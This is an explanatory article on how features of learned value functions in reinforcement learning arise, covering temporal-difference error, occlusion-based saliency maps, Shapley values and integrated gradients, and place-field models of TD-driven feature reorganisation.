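# What the features of a learned value function depend on, and the role of temporal-difference error

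## Value functions, temporal-difference error and learned features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training gradually changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward. Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In modern systems a neural network computes this prediction from raw input, such as the pixels of a video game. By the end of training, its output depends heavily on some parts of the picture and hardly at all on others. Researchers have offered several explanations of how this happens, including one that centres on temporal-difference error, the quantity that drives most learning of value functions.

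### States, returns and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, a starting state and a discount factor. A state describes the situation completely enough that the future depends on nothing earlier. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return from a given moment is the discounted sum of everything the agent collects afterwards:

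G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state s under the policy π is the average return the agent gets when it starts in s and follows π.

A simple example is a game with four squares in a row, A, B, C and D. The agent starts on A, and its policy is always to step right. Stepping right from D picks up a coin worth 1 and ends the episode (one run of the game); no other step earns anything. With γ = 0.9, the values of D, C, B and A are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. The screen also shows a clock that counts the steps taken so far, and a wall whose colour changes at random from one episode to the next. Neither affects the coin or how the agent moves.

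These values depend on the policy as well as the game. If the agent stepped left half the time, it would reach the coin later on average and every square would have a lower value, though the game would be the same. Many agents learn a related function, the action-value function Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Q-learning is the standard method for learning it, and the deep Q-network (DQN) is the neural network version that learned to play Atari games from the screen.

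### Monte Carlo targets, bootstrapped targets and the range between

An agent that does not know the values in advance has to estimate them from experience. The simplest learner keeps a table with one entry per state and, after each visit, moves the entry part of the way towards a target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (target − V(s))

where α is the step size. The methods differ in what they use as the target.

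A Monte Carlo learner uses the return that the agent actually collected, so it must wait until the episode ends. A temporal-difference (TD) learner uses the reward from a single step plus the discounted value that it currently predicts for the next state, s′. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, this target is available immediately, at every step. The gap between target and prediction is the TD error:

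δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s′) counts as zero if the episode has ended. Because the target contains one of the learner's own predictions, researchers call the practice bootstrapping. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the aim as driving the TD error to zero, at which point the predictions satisfy the Bellman equation: each state's value equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows.

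Sutton (1988) formalised the TD method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* and used a weather forecaster to contrast it with conventional methods. On Monday the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday a 75% chance. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday straight away. A conventional method waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers it depending on whether rain falls. Sutton favoured the TD method partly because it needs less memory and less computation at any one time, and partly for accuracy, since a single outcome is often a poor estimate of the average outcome. If the coin in the corridor were worth 0 or 2 at random, the Monte Carlo target for square A would jump between 0 and about 1.46 from one episode to the next. The TD target would follow the steadier prediction for B, though that prediction may itself be wrong.

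A whole family of targets lies between these two. A two-step target uses two real rewards and then a prediction, a three-step target uses three, and so on. The λ-return averages all of them, giving the n-step target a weight proportional to λⁿ⁻¹, with λ between 0 and 1. The slides *Eligibility Traces* present this as a way of interpolating between Monte Carlo and TD methods: λ = 0 gives the one-step TD target and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo target. If every prediction in the table starts at zero and α is 0.5, a single pass through the corridor has these results:

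| Prediction after one episode | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD target (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo target (λ = 1) | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| True value | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With the TD target, only D's value has changed after the first episode. In the second episode, the step from C to D produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so C's value begins to rise. B's value begins to rise in the third episode and A's in the fourth. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same pattern in a simulated agent moving towards a goal, where the TD error spreads backwards from the reward to earlier states during training. The paper compares this pattern with recordings of dopamine activity in animals. Once the predictions are right, the step that earns the coin has a TD error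 of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the value function already predicts the full reward.

The errors for the different targets can all be written as sums of TD errors. Sutton showed that the difference between the final outcome and a prediction is the sum of the successive changes in prediction. With rewards and discounting, and with the predictions held fixed during the episode, the Monte Carlo error at a state is the TD error there, plus γ times the next TD error, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on to the end of the episode. The error for the λ-return is the same sum with γλ in place of γ. In a sense, then, a Monte Carlo learner also responds to TD errors, but it uses their discounted sum, in which the predictions for intermediate states cancel out.

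In a table, all these targets lead to the same values, given enough visits and a shrinking step size. With a neural network, this is not guaranteed, and the choice of target can also affect the features the network learns. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* found, in a theoretical analysis, that TD learning and Monte Carlo learning produce different features. Many experiments use a blend of the two targets. For example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, computes its value targets by generalised advantage estimation, which weights TD errors by powers of γλ. A result from a PPO agent is therefore evidence about such a blend, unless the experimenter has set λ to 0 or 1.

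### Two readings of "TD error"

The term "temporal-difference error" has a second definition, which matches the formula above when the values are stored in a table but can differ from it when a network computes them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) compare the "explicit" TD error, which is target minus prediction, with an "implicit" one, which is the difference between successive predictions. These are the predictions for the same state just before and just after an update, and their difference is divided by the step size.

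In a table, the implicit and explicit errors are equal by construction, since the update moves the entry by exactly α times δ. If the prediction is instead a weighted sum of features, updating the weights moves the prediction for the current state by αδ times the squared length of x, the list of that state's feature values. For a state with features (2, 1), the squared length is 5, so the implicit error is five times the explicit one. Updating on a batch of states adds a further condition, because the states affect each other's predictions through their shared weights. Rojas and Lee could not derive a general formula for the relation when the network had even one nonlinear function.

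They also measured the gap on a pole-balancing task and on the Atari game *Breakout*, with four runs each. On both, it was larger for the bigger or more complex network and shrank as learning converged. The existence of the gap is well supported, but the evidence that it grows with nonlinearity is weaker. The pole-balancing comparison added hidden layers and batch updates together, and the two *Breakout* networks had the same number of layers and differed in size, at 0.4 and 6.7 million parameters. The distinction between explicit and implicit TD error matters in practice for algorithms that reuse the error for another purpose. In *Breakout*, when an algorithm used the explicit error to track the average reward, its estimate could diverge, and switching to the implicit error reduced the problem.

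Sutton used "successive predictions" to mean the predictions for two successive observations, today's and tomorrow's. He recommended computing both with the same weights so that changes in the weights would not affect the difference. The implicit error of Rojas and Lee, by contrast, consists entirely of the effect of changed weights. For the study of features, target minus prediction is the quantity to follow, because it multiplies the gradient in each update. As the linear case shows, though, how far the prediction at a state moves depends on the features as well as the size of the error there.

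### Features, heads, actors and critics

A value network's hidden layers convert its input into a list of activations, called the features or the representation. The last layer, the head, takes a weighted sum of these features to produce a single number, the value. This gives V(s) = φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is the feature vector of state s and w is the vector of the head's weights. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) writes this for all states at once as V = Φw and stresses that a single loss trains the features and the head together. The update is called a semi-gradient method because it treats the bootstrapped target as a constant, even though the same network produces it.

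One consequence is that the error reaches the hidden layers only through the head's weights. According to *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021), where rewards are rare, an agent may fit its near-zero values by shrinking those weights towards zero, and the features then almost stop changing. Another consequence is interference, in which an update at one state directly changes the prediction for another. This doesn't happen in a table. If squares C and D have similar features, an update at D will raise the prediction for C in the first episode, before bootstrapping has passed any information from D to C.

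Many agents also have a policy network, called the actor, which chooses actions. The critic predicts value, which provides a baseline for judging how well an action turned out. The two may be separate networks, or they may share their hidden layers and differ only in their output heads. In a shared network, the actor's training also shapes the features, so a feature that the critic's head can use may have come from training the actor.

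An actor and a critic need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The best actor only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. The critic also needs the number of parts remaining, because the reward still to come depends on it. The researchers also trained PPO agents on Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, and estimated how much information the features carried about various quantities. Compared with the features of a shared network, those of a separate critic carried 41% more information about value, 35% more about which training level the agent was in, and 48% less about which action it had just taken. A finding about value-function features in one of these architectures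 may therefore not hold in the other.

### Three kinds of dependence

To say that a value function "depends on" part of its input can mean three different things, and the corridor game separates them.

The true value depends on the agent's square, not on the clock or the colour of the wall. An agent placed on C with the clock at zero would still have a value of 0.9. The game and the policy determine what the true value depends on, regardless of what any network has learned. If the agent's policy were to turn back whenever the wall was red, the true value would also depend on the wall's colour.

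The network's output may depend on inputs other than position. Every training episode starts on A and moves right, so the clock always shows 0 on A, 1 on B, 2 on C and 3 on D. A network that computes value from the clock alone makes the same predictions in training as one that uses the position, so the two have the same error against any target, bootstrapped or Monte Carlo. To distinguish them, someone has to break this pattern, for example by hiding the clock (occlusion) and checking whether the output changes.

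The hidden features may encode more than the output uses. For example, some activations could vary with the colour of the wall while the head gives them zero weight, or weights that make their effects cancel. But the head's only input is the features, so a change in the network's input can change the output only by changing the features.

Garcin and colleagues measure what features encode using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, computed over the situations the agent visits. A high score shows that an observer could recover a quantity from the features, but not that the features respond to it. In the corridor, position and the clock always change together, so features that respond only to position would carry full information about the clock, even though changing the clock alone would not affect them. Testing whether features respond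 to a quantity requires changing that quantity in the input.

There are three competing explanations for which inputs affect a learned value function's output and features. The first gives the main role to TD error, because large errors concentrate the features on states where the reward changes. *Representation learning with reward prediction errors* (2021) similarly suggests that states next to a reward receive a richer representation. The second is that the environment's transitions determine which inputs matter, because a bootstrapped learner passes value from state to state along them and so fits some components of the value function sooner than others. The third is that the variety of training situations matters, because a network stops relying on an accidental cue such as the clock only when training includes enough episodes in which the clock and the position don't match.

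## How sensitivity to occluded inputs is measured

In the corridor game, experimenters can test whether a network relies on the clock by hiding it and checking whether the output changes. Repeating this test over every part of an image measures occlusion sensitivity, which is how much the output depends on each part. The results are usually drawn as a saliency map, which is brightest where hiding something changed the output most.

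### Hiding one region at a time

For a value network, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the original image and note the value.
2. Choose a small region and hide it by blurring, blanking or replacing its pixels.
3. Run the network on the altered image, with the same weights.
4. Record how far the value has moved.
5. Restore the region, choose another and repeat until the regions cover the image.

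If the network predicts 0.9 for the full image and 0.6 with the clock hidden, the change for the clock is 0.3. If it still predicts 0.9 with the coloured wall hidden, the change for the wall is zero.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted this procedure to agents with an actor and a critic. Each agent was a single network with a memory of earlier frames, and the actor and critic shared everything except their output units. To hide the area around a chosen point, the researchers mixed the current frame with a blurred copy of it:

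I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame, A is the blurred copy, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, highest at the chosen point and fading to zero around it. The altered frame I′ is therefore blurry at that point and sharp further away. Earlier frames are unchanged.

They gave each point two scores:

critic score = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

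actor score = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into action probabilities, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences. A change in value from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a critic score of 0.045. Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether hiding an enemy raised or lowered the value. Anyone who needs to know that has to keep the plain difference.

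Scoring every pixel of an 80-by-80 frame would take 6,400 extra runs of the network. Greydanus and colleagues scored one point in every 5-by-5 patch, which takes 256 runs, and enlarged the resulting map to fit the frame.

### Critic and actor maps on Atari games

The clearest result for the critic came from *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. In one sequence, the critic's map was nearly blank at first. Twenty frames later, it was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames while the agent dug the tunnel. In *Space Invaders*, the actor's map highlighted an alien as the agent began to aim, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien shortly before the agent received the reward for hitting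 it.

The critic's maps were bright near upcoming rewards, as the TD-error account predicts. But any accurate critic should respond to those parts of the screen, however it learned, because the true value depends on them.

The actor and critic maps usually differed. By the end of training on *Breakout*, the actor's map was bright at the ball and paddle, and the critic's was bright in the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. A saliency map of a policy is therefore weak evidence about the value function, even when the two share hidden layers.

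To check the method against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. These pixels encoded the expert's move for one group of agents and were random for a control group. The researchers trained both groups to imitate the expert and could not tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested. This is good evidence that blurring can reveal reliance on an accidental cue, although these agents had learned to predict actions, not value.

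### What to put in place of the hidden region

Each way of hiding a region removes different information. Blurring mainly removes the exact position of small objects. It has almost no effect inside a large area of one colour, so a critic that responded to the red of the corridor's wall could score near zero there. Blanking removes the colour but adds a new shape with sharp edges. Greydanus and colleagues warn that a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant.

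The game also affects which method works best. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out that black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so covering an object with a black patch nearly deletes it. They evaluated saliency maps with both black and random pixels, because earlier work on image classifiers had shown that this choice could change the result.

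A "sanity check" replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change considerably. Randomising the output layer changed maps made with the original blurring method less than it changed maps made by plain occlusion.

The size of the hidden region also affects the map. A patch much smaller than the ball may leave enough of it visible for the network to locate it, while a very large patch may hide both the ball and the paddle. Researchers often adjust this and other settings until the map looks reasonable, which favours maps that match their expectations. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings across three methods and scored them with an insertion test. This test starts with a fully hidden image and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, starting with the highest-ranked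 pixels in the map. A map scores higher if the network's output recovers faster. Repeating an analysis with several patch sizes is a simpler precaution.

A third option is to replace the hidden part with something realistic. Suppose the agent is on square C, where the clock always shows 2. One way to hide the clock is to substitute a reading from a randomly chosen moment of the game (marginal replacement). Another is to substitute a reading from a moment that matches everything still visible (conditional replacement). Since the agent's position is still visible, conditional replacement always puts the 2 back. For two networks that both predict 0.90 on C, the average predictions are:

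| How the clock is replaced | Network that uses only the clock | Network that uses only position |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Conditional | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only marginal replacement separates the two networks, but it produces combinations that never occur in play, such as square C with the clock at 0. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly use conditional replacement for this reason, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state cannot be interpreted. But to find out which of two linked inputs a network uses, we have to break the link. The best way to do this, where the game allows it, is to place the agent on C, set the clock to 0 and let the game draw the screen.

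### Redundant inputs and Shapley values

Hiding one region at a time can miss very important inputs. Suppose a network predicts V = max(coin, wall), where coin is 1 if the coin is visible and 0 if not, and wall is 1 if the end wall is visible and 0 if not.

| Coin | Wall | V |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 |
| hidden | visible | 1 |
| visible | hidden | 1 |
| hidden | hidden | 0 |

When the coin and the wall are both visible, hiding either one alone does not change V, so the saliency map is blank. Yet V depends entirely on these two objects, and hiding both changes it by 1.

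Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, account for such combinations. All inputs start hidden and are revealed one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in V when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, whichever of the coin and the wall is revealed first raises V from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets ½.

For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

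Sh(i) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(C with i) − V(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of other inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and V(C) is the prediction when only those inputs are visible. This is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. The shares must add up to the total change, two inputs with the same effect in every combination must get equal shares, an input that never has an effect must get nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two functions must be the same weighted sum of the separate shares.

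Shapley values do not show whether inputs are redundant. The function V = (coin + wall)/2 also gives each object a Shapley value of ½, but hiding either one alone now lowers V by ½. An experimenter who cares about the difference should report the effects of hiding each object alone and both together.

The result also depends on how inputs are hidden. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. It passes two junctions, with expected returns of 8 and 9, and either part of the sign is enough to identify the junction. At the second junction, conditional replacement therefore gives each part a Shapley value of 0.25, half the difference between 9 and the average return of 8.5. The values are equal because both parts carry the same information about the return, and they would be the same for a network that used only one part.

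### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of V with respect to a pixel is the rate at which V changes when that pixel changes very slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel and takes much less computation than 256 occlusions. But the gradient only describes small changes, and an object may need to disappear completely before the prediction changes. Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps hard to read on Atari games, and suggested this was because the changes the maps describe need not look like anything that happens in a game.

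Gradients can also be zero for inputs that affect V. The function min(1, coin + wall) produces the same four values as max(coin, wall) in the table above. When both objects are visible, the sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input has no effect and both gradients are zero, even though removing both objects would change V by 1.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image b, such as a black screen, to the actual image x:

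IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

In the capped example, if the baseline has neither object, both inputs rise together as t goes from 0 to 1, and their sum reaches the cap halfway. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets ½, the same as its Shapley value. Integrated gradients also add up to the total difference in V between the baseline and the actual image. But they depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black object gets no credit, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for its pixels. The faded images along the path are also unlike any the network was trained on.

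Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that integrated gradients and Shapley values performed poorly on networks that predict reward from images. They instead used plain gradients for small grids, where each pixel has its own meaning, and blurring for Atari screens, where an object covers many neighbouring pixels.

### Measuring hidden features

The same procedure can measure how the hidden features respond to part of an image if the experimenter records the change in the feature vector, ½ ‖φ(I) − φ(I′)‖², instead of the change in V. The two measures can give different results because the head may cancel out changes in the features.

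For example, a network might have two features, (coin + colour, colour), with head weights of 1 and −1, where colour is 1 for a red wall. With the coin visible and the wall red, the features are (2, 1) and V is 1. Hiding the colour changes the features to (1, 0) but leaves V at 1, so the output score is 0 and the feature score is 1. The features respond to the colour even though the value does not use it. The mutual-information measure of Garcin and colleagues could not establish this response on its own.

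The feature score depends on the scale of the features, which is arbitrary. Halving every feature and doubling the head's weights leaves all values the same but cuts the score to a quarter. To compare layers or networks, one can divide the score by the typical squared difference between the features of two states.

Researchers can also alter the hidden features and measure the effect on the output. Greydanus and colleagues shrank their agents' memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They called the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. An interface for studying an agent on the platform game *CoinRun* also divides the predicted value among hidden features.

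### Testing the explanations that maps suggest

Even an accurate saliency map can lead to a wrong explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 reinforcement learning papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations, using a version of the Atari games that let them change the game's state directly. The altered screens were therefore ones the game could draw.

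The tunnel in *Breakout* is bright on the map, so the first explanation was that agents learn to aim at tunnels. To test this, the researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways together. If the network recognised tunnels wherever they appeared, the bright area should have moved too. Instead it became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The network's response therefore depended on where the tunnel was, though the original map may have been right about which pixels mattered.

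The second test used *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because the agent died early, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The agent did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the brightness poorly predicted how much each change would harm its play.

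The third explanation was that *Amidar* agents respond more strongly to nearby enemies, as the maps seemed to show. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the maps were weak and inconsistent, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were close to zero.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot confirm them. Their results show that a plausible explanation can fail a direct test, but they tested only one type of agent on two games, so it is unclear how often this happens.

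Michaud and colleagues used maps in this exploratory way to study learned reward functions, networks that predict the reward for a single step, not the value of everything that follows. In their grid game, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which it then covers. The network received the images before and after each move, but its gradients were large only for the second image. The researchers guessed that it predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network predicted almost 1. When there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them, the network predicted almost 0.

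The researchers found a similar shortcut on Atari. Blurring the displayed score had the most consistent effect on the predicted reward in *Seaquest*, a submarine game, while blurring the ball had the most consistent effect in *Breakout*. The games differed because *Seaquest* updates the score in the same frame as the reward, while *Breakout* updates it one step later. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the *Seaquest* predictions became much noisier and the *Breakout* predictions did not change, as expected from the maps.

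These networks learned from the actual rewards, without bootstrapping. A network can therefore learn to depend on an accidental cue, such as a score display, even when it is trained without TD error.

### Value, behaviour and performance

Hiding part of an image can change the predicted value without changing what the agent does. Suppose a deep Q-network gives two actions the values 3 and 2, and hiding an enemy raises them to 5 and 4. The state's value rises by 2, but the best action is the same. Huber and colleagues separate the two effects by also measuring the advantage, which is an action's value minus the state's value. In this example, the advantages stay at 0 and −1.

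The actor score of Greydanus and colleagues has a related weakness. If occlusion adds the same number to every logit, the action probabilities stay the same but the score increases. Subtracting the average from each list of logits before comparing the two lists solves the problem.

Learned reward functions can also change without affecting behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state, doesn't change the best policy. When Michaud and colleagues put a second goal in their grid, the learned rewards were very different from the true ones, yet agents trained on either earned almost the same return. A map of a reward function can't show whether such differences affect behaviour. Testing that directly requires training an agent on the function and seeing how it behaves, which takes much more computation.

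In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argue that explaining a value function is different from explaining an agent's performance. In one example, an agent in a small grid should always move north, and its expected return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. When the agent's coordinates are unknown, the prediction is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5. But hiding that coordinate from the agent would not affect its performance, because it would still move north.

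Noughts and crosses is the opposite case. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every position has a value of 0 and every square has a Shapley value of 0. But if the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent must see them to block the third. To measure this kind of importance, Beechey and colleagues hide inputs from the policy and calculate the return the agent would then receive. They call the general framework Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL).

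Measuring the predictions is still the right way to find out what a value function depends on. The SVERL argument shows that a map of those predictions is not enough to explain the agent's behaviour or success. It is also a reason to choose test states with different values, because a network that correctly predicts 0 everywhere produces a blank map whatever its features encode.

### Methods available in 2025 and 2026

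The 2025 version of SVERL gives separate Shapley values for an agent's behaviour, its actual return and its predicted return. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because exact Shapley values require a prediction for every combination of visible inputs. There are 256 combinations for 8 inputs and more than a million for 20.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that reduces the computation required. To explain a value function, FastSVERL trains one network to predict the agent's value estimate when some inputs are hidden, and a second to produce the Shapley values for any state in a single pass. On a version of the code-breaking game *Mastermind* with 8 inputs and 53 states, the approximations for the agent's actions and returns had a mean squared error below 0.01.

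Training also converged on versions with up to 36 inputs, where the researchers explained the agent's choice of action. They could not check these results against the true Shapley values because the games were too large to calculate them exactly. An Atari frame of 80 by 80 pixels has 6,400 inputs, which an experimenter would probably have to group into regions or objects first. Occlusion is therefore still the simpler starting point for image-based agents in 2026. Experimenters can then change the game itself to test ideas drawn from the occlusion map.

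FastSVERL can also track a value function during training. Beechey and Şimşek trained its explanation networks alongside a deep Q-network on the small *Mastermind* game. With one or two explanation updates for each agent update, the explanation networks' errors rose sharply when the agent's policy improved quickly. With 10 or 50, the errors stayed fairly low throughout training.

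## The view that temporal-difference error ties features to reward changes

A saliency map can show what a trained value function responds to, but not how training produced that response. One explanation is that the hidden features learn only from TD errors, which early in training are largest where the agent collects a reward it did not predict. On this view, the features become most detailed around changes in reward. The argument is attractive because it needs very few assumptions about the game or the network.

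### How an error changes the features

Write the value as V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, where each φⱼ is a hidden feature and wⱼ is its head weight, and let θ stand for all the weights in the hidden layers. Training reduces ½(target − V(s))² and treats the target as a constant. By the chain rule, one step changes the hidden weights by

Δθ = α × δ × Σⱼ wⱼ ∇φⱼ(s)

The gradient ∇φⱼ(s) is the rate at which the feature changes with each hidden weight. Suppose a feature is φ = max(0, u·x), where x is the input and u is the feature's list of hidden weights. When the feature is above zero, its gradient is x. With a step size of 0.1, a TD error of 0.5, a head weight of 2 and the input (1, 0, 1), the update adds (0.1, 0, 0.1) to u.

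The temporal-difference error δ multiplies every other term in the feature update, so a state whose prediction already equals its target doesn't change the features, however large the reward there. An unexpected reward produces a large change in the features that the head uses.

This view describes where training comes from, and it has two limits. First, in a random game, individual errors can be nonzero even when they average zero. If the coin in the corridor were worth 0 or 2, a perfect prediction of 1 would still produce errors of −1 and +1, which would keep pushing the hidden weights back and forth. Second, interference from training on other states can change a state's features even when that state has no error.

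The link is tightest in an idealised case from *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, where each state has its own features and the states share only the head, with weights w. On average, an update moves the features of state s by α × (how often the agent visits s) × (the average TD error at s) × w, where α is the step size. With a single value to predict, the features of all states move along the same line, w, and how far and in which direction they move depends on the TD errors.

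### The order of learning in the corridor

The four-square corridor shows how this concentrates early learning. With γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.5, a table of values and every value starting at 0, the errors in the first three episodes are:

| Episode | TD errors at A, B, C, D | Monte Carlo errors at A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.365, 0.405, 0.45, 0.5 |
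| 3 | 0, 0.2025, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.182, 0.203, 0.225, 0.25 |

If these errors trained a network's features, only the square next to the coin would affect the features in the first episode, whereas a Monte Carlo learner would train on all four squares from the start.

The TD error is concentrated at D only at first. D's share of the total falls from 100% to 53% and then to 28%, close to the 29% it has throughout Monte Carlo training. A smaller step size slows this decline. With a step size of 0.01, D's value takes 69 episodes to get halfway to 1. Neural networks usually learn in small steps, so the early period could be long enough to matter.

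### Why changes in reward matter

A game that pays the same reward at every step gives a value function nothing to distinguish. The Bellman equation shows this. If x′ is the state after x, and E is the average over possible next states, then V(x) = r(x) + γ E V(x′). Subtracting E V(x′) from both sides gives

V(x) − E V(x′) = r(x) − (1 − γ) E V(x′)

The left side is the average drop in value from one state to the next. In a game that never ends, with γ near 1, the term (1 − γ) E V(x′) is close to the average reward per step, so the value drops by roughly the reward minus this average.

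Suppose an agent walks around a ring of ten squares and gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves one particular square. The average reward is 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the value is 10.46 on the rewarded square and 9.55 on the next one, a drop of about 0.9. The value rises by about 0.1 on each of the other nine steps. If leaving any square gave a reward of 1, the value would stay at 100.

TD errors follow the same pattern once a network has learned the overall level of reward. It can learn this level through the head's bias, a constant added to the output, without using the features. If the network predicts the same value c everywhere, its TD error is r + γc − c, or r − (1 − γ)c. When c equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, the error is the reward minus the average reward. From then on, departures from the average reward drive learning in the features.

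"Reward changes" is a slightly misleading name for these departures. Suppose an agent spends half its time in a room where it receives a reward of 1 per step and half in a room where it receives none. Once the network has learned the average, the errors are +0.5 throughout the first room and −0.5 throughout the second, and are no larger at the door. The states that stand out mathematically are those with unusual rewards, which lie at a boundary only when the reward is brief, as with a coin.

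### Simulated features that gather near rewards

Some of the most direct support for this view comes from models of the hippocampus, a brain region where many neurons fire only when the animal is in particular places. Each simulated neuron responds most strongly at one location, its centre, and more weakly farther away.

In *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, TD errors adjust the centre and width of each unit. A positive error pulls nearby centres towards the place where it occurred and widens the units, while a negative error does the reverse. When the researchers trained an agent in a small grid, units near the reward moved towards it and units far away hardly moved. They described this in terms of changes in predicted reward, which rises only slightly with a step towards a distant reward but much more with the same step close to the reward. The simulated units also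 changed in width near the reward, but units recorded in animals apparently do not.

In the same model, a large error does not always attract features. In a sorting task, the agent had to classify numbers as above or below a boundary. It made most of its mistakes near the boundary, so negative errors were common there, and the units moved away from it. Units gathered at the boundary only when the researchers reversed the sign of the error for half of the units. This repulsion may be partly a product of the model, which leaves the head weight out of the feature update because it is unclear whether neurons have access to it. In the full formula, a negative error combined with a negative head weight strengthens a feature.

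Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization*, tracked the order of changes more closely. Their agent learned to walk along a track from a start at −0.75 to a reward at 0.5, and TD errors adjusted each unit's height, centre and width. Activity increased first at the reward, while the agent still spent most of its time near the start, and later increased at the start too. In a two-dimensional arena, activity spread from the reward back along the agent's path, much as the TD errors spread in the corridor.

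They also derived an approximation for how much the parameter that sets a unit's height should change:

change in height parameter ≈ 2 × (ηₐ/η) × (critic weight)²

Here ηₐ is the learning rate for the height parameter and η is the rate for the critic's weights. With the paper's rates of 0.0001 and 0.01, a unit with a critic weight of 1 gains 0.02. The formula fitted the simulated heights well. It implies that units end up strongest where the value is high, whether or not the reward changes there, so the build-up at the reward is only an early stage of learning.

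These simulations make the TD-error account plausible, but they differ greatly from a network that plays games from pixels. The researchers designed each unit to cover one place, and the actor and critic shared these units, so some of the reorganisation may come from learning to act. The build-up at the reward also weakened as Kumar and colleagues added units, possibly because a large population can predict value without changing its features much. Kumar and Pehlevan (2026) address this weakening in *Preserving TD-Driven Place-Field Reorganization at Scale* by analysing how feature changes depend on network size under two ways of scaling the network.

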